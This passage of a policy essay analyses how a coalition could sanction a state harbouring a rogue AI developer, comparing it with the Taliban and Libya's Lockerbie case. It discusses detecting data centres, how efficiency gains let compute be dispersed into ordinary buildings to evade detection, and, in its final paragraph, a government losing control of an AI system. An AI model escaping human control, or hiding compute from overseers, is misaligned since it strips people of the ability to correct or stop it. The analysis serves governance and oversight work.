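Data centres are at least easier to find than most of what the Taliban smuggled. Scher and colleagues think sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The coalition could therefore probably see the haven's main site from the beginning, without having to rely on a neighbour's word as the Council relied on Pakistan's.

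Better training methods would erode this advantage too. If training a certain system takes 10,000 chips today, sixfold annual efficiency gains would reduce that to about 280 after two years, and threefold gains to about 1,100. The haven could then split its chips among ordinary-looking buildings. Even if the coalition found a data centre, shutting it down would still require force or the host's consent, whether given freely or under pressure.

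### Bargaining with a haven

As with Libya, sponsors whose coalition is weakening need to offer something that smugglers can't supply. A government hosting a rogue developer might want foreign investment, normal trade and a secure supply of chips for its own companies. The sponsors could offer all of these if the government closes the project.

But delay hurt Libya, whose oil industry was running short of parts, whereas a haven might gain from it. If the developer's AI system improved every month, the haven's government would have reason to keep talking and wait for a better offer. The sponsors would be under pressure to settle quickly, as the government would know, and might have to make their best offer before anyone could tell whether the sanctions were working.

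The sponsors of sanctions would also have to decide what counts as surrender. UN officials could watch the two Lockerbie suspects get off an aircraft in the Netherlands, but AI models are easy to copy, so nobody could be sure that a haven had handed over or deleted every copy. Chips are easier to count, and under the MIRI draft, measures against a haven would end once inspectors had verified that it had surrendered or destroyed its large clusters, perhaps with safeguards against further research. The sponsors would then be asking for years of inspections, a much larger demand than the handover Libya resisted for seven years.

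A government that had lost control of an AI system might accept the coalition's demands and still be unable to meet them. More sanctions would only make it poorer. The coalition would do more good by sending engineers to help shut the machines down safely and promising not to punish the government for admitting the problem. It would have to keep its chip embargo narrow enough to let those engineers bring in their equipment.
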